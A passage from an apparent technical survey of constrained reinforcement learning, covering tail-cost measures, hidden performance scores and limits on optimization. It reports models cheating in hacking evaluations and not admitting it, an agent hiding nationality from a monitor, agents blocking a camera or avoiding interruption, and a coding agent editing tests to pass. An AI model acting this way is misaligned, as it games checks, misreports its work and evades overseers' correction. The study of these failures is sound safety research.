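Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities. Like Xu and Mannor, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is achieved by some policy. A budget halfway between two others therefore allows at least the average of their returns. So R is concave, and each further unit cut from the budget lowers the return by at least as much as the one before.

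The theorem does not cover a budget of zero, because costs cannot be negative and so no policy can stay strictly below zero. The theorem also requires randomised policies. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the set of achievable frequencies is not convex when the agent must act deterministically, and it needs an extra assumption to close the duality gap. Without mixing, the agent in the example has to use B, which returns 80, so the lost return rises from 12.5 to 20. Small changes in the budget then have no effect on the return, so the multiplier of 0.5 no longer applies.

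The limit on which policies a neural network can represent causes little loss of optimality by itself. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the visit frequencies of the original policy and the network's version differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1, while the largest possible difference is 2. The loss of optimality approaches zero as the network becomes more expressive.

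Training weakens the price interpretation much more. A typical algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C(π) − d))

where α is a step size. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the average cost exceeds the budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that this rule accumulates past errors, which makes λ oscillate and overshoot. They damp it with terms for the current error and its rate of change. Some newer methods learn a separate multiplier for each state, and according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this amplifies the oscillations. The value of λ on the last day of training may therefore depend on where in a swing the training stopped.

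Implementation choices also affect the multiplier, λ. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the cap on its value. With a cap of 2, the average cost on a simulated drone task was over 13 times the limit. A cap of 5 brought it well within the limit, but on tasks whose cost was already low, high caps could reduce the reward. When the multiplier stays at its cap, its value reflects only the designers' choice of cap. Under a budget of zero, the update can never lower λ, so its final value depends on the starting value and the length of training, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO*.

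Designers can avoid these problems by training agents at two or more budgets and dividing the difference in return by the difference in average cost. This estimate still includes any training shortfall, but it does not depend on the algorithm's internal settings.

### From the average to the tail

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well below a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The multiplier update uses only the average, so it cannot detect this.

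Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures these bad episodes. For an episode cost C and a fraction α between 0 and 1,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) · ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the smallest cost that at least a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. This is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. For the policy above, CVaR_0.1 is 100, CVaR_0.2 is 50, and at α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average of 10. (Some papers label the same quantity by the fraction left out, so that "CVaR at 95%" refers to the worst 5%.) Unlike the worst-case return J_W, CVaR describes unlucky episodes under a single model.

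Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR_0.1 is within the budget. A tail-safe policy can still have some episodes over budget. For example, if the ten worst of 100 episodes include one with a cost of 160 and nine with a cost of 10 each, their average is 25, which meets a budget of 25.

A limit on the average also limits the tail, but only loosely. Since costs are never negative, CVaR_0.1 can be at most ten times the average. To guarantee that the tail cost stays at or below 25 this way, designers would have to set the average budget at 2.5.

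The two-policy example shows how differently the two measures can respond. Suppose policy A has a cost of 50 in every episode and policy B has a cost of 10. The table gives the best mixture for several average budgets.

| Average budget | Probability of A | Return | Price | Tail cost (CVaR_0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 0.375 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 82 | 18 | 50 |
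| 11.5 | 0.0375 | 80.75 | 19.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 10 |

Tightening the average budget from 50 to 14 lowers the return by 18 and leaves the tail cost unchanged, because A still accounts for all of the worst tenth of episodes. Tightening it further to 10 lowers the return by only 2 but lowers the tail cost by 40. The multiplier is 0.5 throughout this range, so it doesn't reflect this difference in the effect on the tail cost.

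When the budget limits the tail directly, the return changes less regularly with the budget. With these two policies, a tail budget of 49 allows a return of 81.95, and a tail budget of 50 allows 100, since the agent can then always use A. Just below 50, the return rises by 0.05 per unit of budget, but at 50 it jumps by 18. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proves that duality can hold for tail limits under further conditions, and almost holds for sufficiently expressive neural networks. Its practical method has to search heuristically for an auxiliary threshold, so designers cannot be sure that the conditions hold for their problem.

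### Tail costs in navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost tails of policies trained with five standard algorithms that limit average cost. Three combine a multiplier with a common learning method, either SAC, PPO, or trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and the other two are CPO and FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO. The tasks came from Safety Gymnasium. In PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, a simulated robot drives to targets among hazards, and in PointButton1 it must press the right button. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and had a budget of 25 safety violations. They tested each trained policy on 100 episodes with new layouts and averaged the results over one to four training runs.

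| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
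| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

In the worst tenth of episodes, the safety cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average, so in most of the table the algorithms failed at their own objective. Only CPO on PointGoal1 was within budget on average but over it in the tail.

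The researchers then tried to bring the tail within budget using four kinds of stricter constraint:

- The agent pursues reward only in states from which a learned predictor expects it to stay safe.
- The agent observes how much of its budget remains and receives a penalty once it has overspent.
- The multiplier responds to the tail of recent episode costs instead of their average.
- A neural network predicts the whole distribution of future costs for each action, and the agent pays for the upper part of it.

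None of the 17 operating points (pairs of return and tail cost) compared on PointGoal1, including one for an unconstrained agent, was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Two kinds of agent, one with the tail-driven multiplier and one with the predicted cost distribution, were also tested on PointButton1 and failed in the same way.

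No agent met the tail limit, so these results do not show how much return a well-trained agent would lose by meeting it. A robot that stood still would presumably meet the limit on PointGoal1 with a return near zero, so agents with almost no return and a tail cost above 130 were far from the best policy available. Much of the lost return must therefore come from training rather than from the limit itself.

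### Locomotion and the conditions for a safe tail

The outcome was quite different when simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each step above the limit cost 1, and the budget was again 25. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, an algorithm that penalises the upper part of the predicted cost distribution and explores optimistically. They counted a method as safe on a task only if every training run produced a tail-safe policy.

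| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was safe on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d, one of its five runs slightly exceeded the limit, with a tail cost of 28.3. Its return on HalfCheetah was about 12% below SAC-Lagrangian's, though SAC-Lagrangian's return varied enormously between runs. On Ant, SAC-Lagrangian was also tail-safe and had a higher return, so OQ-SAC's lower tail cost did not make it more compliant. On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian all had unsafe tail costs and average returns of at most 8.

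The locomotion results do not depend on penalising the tail, since a version of OQ-SAC that penalised only the average predicted cost was also safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In a single run on HalfCheetah, training SAC-Lagrangian with an average budget of 10 instead of 25 also produced a tail-safe policy, but its return was only 1,693. All versions of OQ-SAC used a fixed multiplier that the researchers chose for each task, which may explain part of the method's success.

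Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its tail costs without losing much return if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of its test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900 on both. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total. That is too few, because an agent needs acceptable costs in nearly all episodes to keep the worst tenth within budget.

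This explanation seems plausible for these tasks. A runner can stay just below a speed limit in every episode and lose little reward, whereas a hazard between a robot and its target forces a detour that depends on the layout. But the explanation is close to circular, because a policy that is safe and productive in almost every episode already meets most of the requirements for a safe tail. It is more useful for diagnosing trained agents than for predicting which tasks allow a safe tail.

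The researchers also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern, as its return was slightly negative. Its tail cost was 116 even though 94% of its episodes were within budget. The six unsafe episodes must have cost at least 177 each on average, or seven times the budget. A high share of safe episodes is therefore not enough if the few failures are severe.

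On every locomotion task in the study, at least one method kept the tail within budget, but no method did so on any navigation task. Some other difference between the two groups of tasks could therefore explain the result.

### How often the average misleads

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, trained 175 policies, using seven methods on five tasks with five random seeds each. Of these, 18 (about 10%) met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. The share is at least as high among only the policies that met the average budget. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern.

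The 10% figure depends heavily on the experiment's design. Hou and colleagues replaced the tasks' own costs with an artificial one that combined a small penalty for large actions with occasional spikes, so that a policy could have an acceptable average cost and still have a bad tail. They also tested each policy on only 20 episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode. The result shows that the problem can occur across several tasks, but 10% is not an estimate of how often it occurs in real applications.

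Algorithms that all reduce the average cost can still differ in the tail. In *SHAPO* (2026), standard methods and their modified versions both lowered average cost on two locomotion tasks, but only the modified versions consistently reduced the highest-cost episodes.

### Reporting results at several budgets

The same safety budget can sharply reduce an agent's return on one task and barely affect it on another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained agents with task-specific budgets and then with a uniform budget of 20. For PPO-Lagrangian, tightening the budget from 35 to 20 on a box-pushing task cut the return from 4.77 to 1.81 (62%), and tightening it from 40 to 20 on a button-pressing task cut the return from 8.96 to 2.62 (71%). On three locomotion tasks, the uniform budget was four times the usual budget of 5, but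 it raised returns by only 1% to 7%.

Li and colleagues conclude that budgets should scale with a task's difficulty, because a uniform budget is too loose for some tasks and too tight for others. Scaling makes algorithms easier to compare, but it is a poor way to set a safety requirement because a collision is no less harmful in a harder task. Wagner and colleagues object to positive budgets for this reason, arguing that they mix the problem's specification with a tuning parameter. They recommend a budget of zero where any violation would be catastrophic.

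They also retrained several algorithms with a looser budget of 15 and measured the share of episodes without any violation. On a task where a car drives in circles, this share fell from 81% to 44% for TRPO-Lagrangian and from 99% to 54% for CPO. The researchers report that the looser budget did not substantially improve rewards on easier tasks like this one. That is true of TRPO-Lagrangian, whose average return, with unsafe episodes counted as zero, fell from 11 to 6.8. But CPO's rose from 0.96 to 8.3 on the same measure, so an evaluator's impression of CPO would depend heavily on which budget they tested.

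Evaluators should therefore report return, average cost and tail cost together, at several budgets, alongside the return of an unrestricted agent. They should measure all three on the same episodes and state the episode length, the fraction α and the number of test episodes. Designers should still set the requirement by the harm they are willing to accept, even if the curve shows that a looser budget would sacrifice much less return.

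CPO's result on PointGoal1 shows why return, average cost and tail cost are all necessary. CPO's return was about 23 points lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's, but its average cost was 19 rather than 47, a tradeoff some designers might accept. However, its tail cost was 139, compared with 110 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so its worst episodes were more harmful.

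## Testing for benefits that the nominal return does not record

A budget can limit only the costs that designers define, and an evaluator can measure only the harms that occur during testing. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers, and a filter makes it drive slowly near shelves. The robot delivers fewer parcels, so its nominal return falls. The nominal return can omit the filter's benefit for three reasons, each of which needs a different test.

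| Why the benefit is missing | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits something that matters | The robot scratches the shelves, and the reward ignores scratches | Score each run a second time, with a measure hidden from the agent |
| The harmful event never occurs in the nominal model | The simulator contains no people, so nobody steps in front of the robot | Inject the event |
| The harmful event is too rare to move the average | A pallet falls into the aisle once in 100,000 runs | Create conditions in which the event is common |

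An evaluator who picks the wrong test may find no benefit. The evaluator needs to simulate pedestrians to see how the robot reacts to them, and needs to count scratches separately to detect that damage.

### A second score that the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of small environments with two scores. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. In most environments, the agent walks across a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for every step.

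In one environment, a box blocks the short route. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, nobody can get it out again, and the agent loses 10 points of performance but no reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short route earns a reward of 45 and a performance of 35, while a longer route that leaves the box movable earns 43 on both. A rule against pushing boxes into corners therefore lowers reward by 2 and raises performance by 8, but an evaluator who saw only the reward would see only the loss.

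A restriction can also leave the best visible return unchanged. In a boat race, the agent earns 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, and moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing around the track. A rule against turning back would not lower the best visible return, and its whole benefit would appear in the hidden score, which measures progress around the track.

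Leike and colleagues trained one agent with each of two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both agents learned to earn high rewards in the box and boat environments but scored poorly on hidden performance. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the tests with language models, which read the grid as text. In one task, a tile on the short route carries a penalty of 30. The visible reward includes this penalty only in the half of episodes where a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

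This gap does not show that the model took advantage of the supervisor's absence, because an agent that crosses the tile once in every unsupervised episode has a gap of 15 whatever it does when the supervisor is present. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present, so they were losing visible reward too.

The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible reward. Before training, these models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap. Two of the three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with visible scores of about 25 and hidden scores of about 10, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Both gaps are about 15, but the models probably behaved differently. An agent that crossed the tile in every episode would lose 15 on average from the visible penalty alone, so it could not reach a visible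 score of 40. The larger model must mostly have avoided the tile when the supervisor was present and crossed it otherwise.

The difference changes the measured effect of banning the tile. Suppose the long route takes four extra steps. For an agent that crosses only when unsupervised, the ban lowers the visible return by 2 and raises the hidden score by 13. For an agent that always crosses, the ban raises the visible return by 11 and the hidden score by 26. Evaluators should therefore report both scores separately for supervised and unsupervised episodes.

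A low hidden score can also result from incomplete instructions. Çağatan and Zhao did not state the goal in their prompts. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The related model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without that instruction, so the missing instruction explains only part of the first model's failure.

The second score must not be used in training or selection. If designers train ten agents and deploy the one that does best on the second score, they have started to optimize that score and need another one to judge the result.

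### Cheating on scored tasks

Nobody can write down a complete performance function for a realistic task, so evaluators also check how an agent got its result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for tests in which a model has to hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Finding the string counts as success. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a second check, in which another language model reads the record of each run and marks actions that break the rules or fall outside the task.

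Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI treats the rates it measured as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often the model tried to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more.

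Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable substitute for the monitor. They did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and sometimes they mentioned it and cheated anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

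NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search transcripts of earlier evaluations for cheating, then had people confirm each successful case. In one type, which NIST calls solution contamination, an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. NIST warns that its tool may miss cases.

Cheating can make a restriction seem to hurt performance more than it does. Suppose an unrestricted agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by looking up the answers online, while an agent without internet access solves 62, all honestly. The restriction lowers the visible score by 8 tasks but raises the number of honest solutions from 60 to 62.

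### Why a capable optimizer can do worse than an uninformed policy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens when a highly capable agent maximises a proxy reward, which only approximates what its designers want. It compares this agent with an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the designers' wishes, such as a neural network with random weights. A robot controlled by such a network would fall over and lie there. It would be useless but mostly harmless, because causing serious harm takes skill.

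They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which means fewer outages, and changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Its score improves, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely than if the agent had done nothing.

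Designers can forbid this trick once they know about it, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues make this precise by asking how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain. In a simplified version of their model, each outcome is worth 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise. A fraction p of outcomes is safe, and each outcome is attainable with probability a. For the agent to achieve an average value V greater than p, the proxy must contain at least

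(1/a) · [V·log₂(V/p) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − p))] bits

The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a arises because the designers do not know in advance which outcomes the agent can reach, so the proxy has to identify many safe ones.

With p = 0.001, a = one in a million and V = 0.5, the bound is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitively large. They estimate that specifying a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one, so it reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

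The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. This is unrealistic, since people who object to one blackout will object to others. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards but still assumes independence between groups. Both versions concern a proxy that designers fix in advance, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that learning people's preferences during operation might help.

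### Limited optimization

If full optimization of a proxy is harmful and no optimization is useless, something in between may be better. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that starts from a reference distribution over policies and maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the reference)

The parameter λ sets the strength of optimization. The solution multiplies each policy's reference probability by e^(λ × its proxy reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At λ = 0 the agent follows the reference distribution, and as λ grows it comes closer to fully maximizing the proxy.

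In this invented example, an agent chooses a change to a piece of software. Under the reference, 49.9% of changes do nothing, 50% fix a bug, and 0.1% edit the tests so that everything passes. The three kinds of change have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and true values of 0, 1 and −50.

| λ | Chance of editing the tests | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.23 |
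| 3 | 3.7% | −0.93 |
| Full maximisation | 100% | −50 |

A little optimization helps because it mostly shifts probability from useless changes to real fixes. More generally, the true value's rate of change at λ = 0 equals the covariance between proxy reward and true value under the reference. In the example, this covariance is 0.17. If it were negative, even slight optimization would lower the true value.

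Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the limit on the proxy's information about the true reward, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a higher expected true value than the best uninformed policy. This theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires finite sets of policies and outcomes. It also requires some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value once the environment and true reward are known, since otherwise there would be nothing to choose between them. It does not require independent rewards.

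The proof constructs a proxy by adding independent random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward, so the average covariance is positive. Real designers cannot write down the true reward, so they cannot copy it, and the errors in their proxies may favour the policies that do most harm. The theorem gives no method for finding a suitable λ, and the λ that works might be so small that the gain is negligible. Designers cannot use the proxy reward to choose λ, because in the example it keeps rising as the true value collapses. They have to measure a hidden score at several values of λ.

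### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the harm from optimization without requiring designers to know which actions are harmful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea, which Jessica Taylor developed, and gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash.

The agent needs a reference policy, such as a model of how a competent person would act. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. This gives a bound on harm:

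1. Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the reference. The quantilizer removes the lower-ranked actions and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so its own probability Q(a) is at most P(a)/q.
2. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then c(a)·Q(a) ≤ c(a)·P(a)/q for every action.
3. Adding this up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/q

The bound holds for every non-negative cost, including ones the designers have never thought of. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. With q = 0.01 and a reference risk of one in a million, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in ten thousand.

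Drawing n actions from the reference and executing the one with the highest proxy reward has a similar guarantee. The cost of the chosen action is at most the total cost of all n, so its expected cost is at most n times the reference's. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests another way to build a quantilizer, by sampling from a generative model conditioned on a high score, but raises doubts about how much safety this adds.

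In the software example, q = 0.5 gives a 0.2% chance of editing the tests and an expected true value of 0.90, twice that of the reference. The expected true value falls to 0.49 at q = 0.1 and to −4.1 at q = 0.01. Editing the tests has the highest proxy reward, so each reduction in q raises its probability by the full factor that the bound allows. As with λ, the bound limits the damage but does not identify the best setting.

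As with limits on KL divergence, the protection depends on the reference. If the reference causes a disaster in 1% of cases, then with q = 0.01 the bound is 100%, which is no protection. If those disasters also have the highest proxy rewards, the quantilizer will choose only disasters. This could easily happen with a language model as the reference, since successful cheating tends to raise the score. If a model cheated successfully in 2% of runs and those runs always ranked highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 would cheat every time. Designers should therefore measure how often the reference cheats before they choose q. Even a reference based on careful human demonstrations may be unsafe in situations unlike the ones demonstrated.

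An agent that quantilizes every step separately can raise the probability of a particular sequence by a factor of 1/q at each step. With q = 0.5, the total factor after 20 steps can exceed a million. To keep the total factor at or below 1/q, the agent has to sample whole plans or policies, which requires a reference distribution over them.

### Limiting optimization over many steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a method for tasks in which an early action can corrupt a later evaluation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it seems for the future. This judgement must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but training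 gives it no incentive to make preparations that the overseer does not consider useful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple to check the program properly. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that poor programs could pass, so it earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests it never saw. Over ten training runs for each method, MONA gave a lower measured reward but better results on the separate tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, which they think affected how it learned.

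The second task was to review loan applications without using nationality. The model had an incentive to use it, because nationality always matched the correct decision in the data, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The model first rewrote the application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the first step. Both training methods produced almost no penalties, so by this measure both agents were fair. Changing only the nationality in each application, however, sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance and did not affect the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English rather than Welsh.

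The monitor provided a second score, but the agent trained against it and learned to satisfy it without obeying the rule. Changing a single fact in the input was a better test because it measured whether that fact affected the decision. The MONA agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent, but about as much as is possible without using nationality, so the reward it missed depended on information the designers did not want it to use.

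In the third task, an agent in a gridworld had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon, which is the number of steps ahead it optimized. When the overseer's approval was accurate, agents with a one-step horizon did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents with short horizons could fail to complete the task, but some with intermediate horizons still performed well without blocking the camera. The best horizon therefore depends on how accurate the approval is.

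The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. When approval in the loan task depended on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers.

All three tasks contained a trick for the agent to find, so they show that a benefit is possible but not how large it would be in ordinary use. If the reward were accurate, MONA could only lower the best true return, because it discourages good strategies whose value an overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at the time. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. To measure properly how much true return MONA loses, a test would also need tasks in which an accurate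 reward makes long-term planning useful.

### Injecting an event that the model leaves out

If an event never occurs in the nominal model, even a perfect performance function cannot record how an agent handles it. The standard example is a person switching the agent off. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outside work more important.

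Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than part of its task. Roughly, they call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, even when interruptions become almost certain in some situations. Such an agent neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

Safe interruptibility can lower the return. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 per step on a route where an interruption may cause it to lose some reward, or 0.9 per step on a route without interruptions. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first route is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, but less than 1.75 if interruptions occur at least half the time. The second route is worth 1.8, so an agent that maximises its return under interruptions will take it to avoid them. A safely interruptible agent will take the first route and lose at least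 0.05, and the return does not record the safety gained.

Some learning algorithms are already safely interruptible. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action next. Interruptions do not change that assumption, so under suitable conditions on exploration, Q-learning still learns the best uninterrupted policy. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including forced ones, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple modification to Sarsa fixes this. These single-agent results do not automatically extend to groups. El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found conditions that are sufficient for safe interruptibility when agents learn about joint actions but not when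 each learns independently. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, a tile in a corridor stops the agent half the time, and the agent then loses 1 per step until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can prevent the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12. The detour earns 38. The direct route earns 42 without an interruption and −100 with one, for an average of −29. A ban on pressing the button would therefore lower the visible return by 67 but raise the hidden score by 4, because the hidden score counts only uninterrupted episodes.

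The switch is meant to stop the robot from hitting warehouse workers, but neither number measures this benefit because the environment contains no workers. To measure it, a tester would have to add workers who sometimes enter the corridor and count the collisions with and without the ban.

In the experiment, A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not, but only after the researchers made it learn from the action it had carried out during an interruption rather than the one it had proposed. A safety property that holds in theory can therefore depend on a small software detail, which is a good reason to test it.

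In Çağatan and Zhao's version, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score of 41.3. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and, when stopped, concluded that it had picked up the item. The same model might behave differently if it understood the tile. Testers should therefore vary the appearance, timing and explanation of the injected event. They should also use the same events for the restricted and unrestricted agents, and keep some out of training so that the agents cannot learn to expect them.

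### Making rare events common

Suppose the falling pallet from the warehouse example causes a crash that reduces the return by 10,000. If a pallet falls in one of every 100,000 runs, these crashes lower the expected return by 0.1. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 across runs, the average of 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.6, and those runs will probably include no falling pallet.

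Testers can instead drop a pallet in every run. If the filter reduces the chance of a crash from 100% to 20%, it prevents an average loss of 8,000 per fall, or 0.08 per ordinary run. The filter would then be worthwhile even if it reduced the return from deliveries by 0.05 per run, although 1,000 ordinary runs would be very unlikely to show this. Testers can convert the benefit per fall into a benefit per run because the nominal model includes falls and their probability. For an event that the model omits, they can measure the benefit per event but need another source for its probability. In both cases, staged events have to resemble real ones.

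A stress test can also change the environment. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a bridge over lava, then moved the bridge by one cell. The average return in the new layout was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. A rule that kept agents as far from the lava as possible might have lengthened their route in the original layout, and its benefit would have appeared only after the bridge moved.

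Better training may reduce the need for this kind of protection. The language models that Çağatan and Zhao trained improved steadily on the lava task, but the same training widened the gap between visible and hidden scores in the boat race. Leike and colleagues had predicted such a difference. An agent that falls into lava loses reward, so it has an incentive to become more robust, but a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it. As agents improve, a restriction against lava may therefore become unnecessary while one that compensates for a faulty reward becomes more valuable.

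For language models, a very difficult task can also be a stress test. AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, which left it with no solution. The model kept trying, and it wrote and ran code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. On a solvable task, the model might have found the answer before trying this. Evaluators can deliberately include a few impossible tasks to see what an agent does when honest work cannot succeed. If an agent appears to solve one, either it has cheated or the scoring is wrong.

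## Measuring restrictions on language-model agents that use tools

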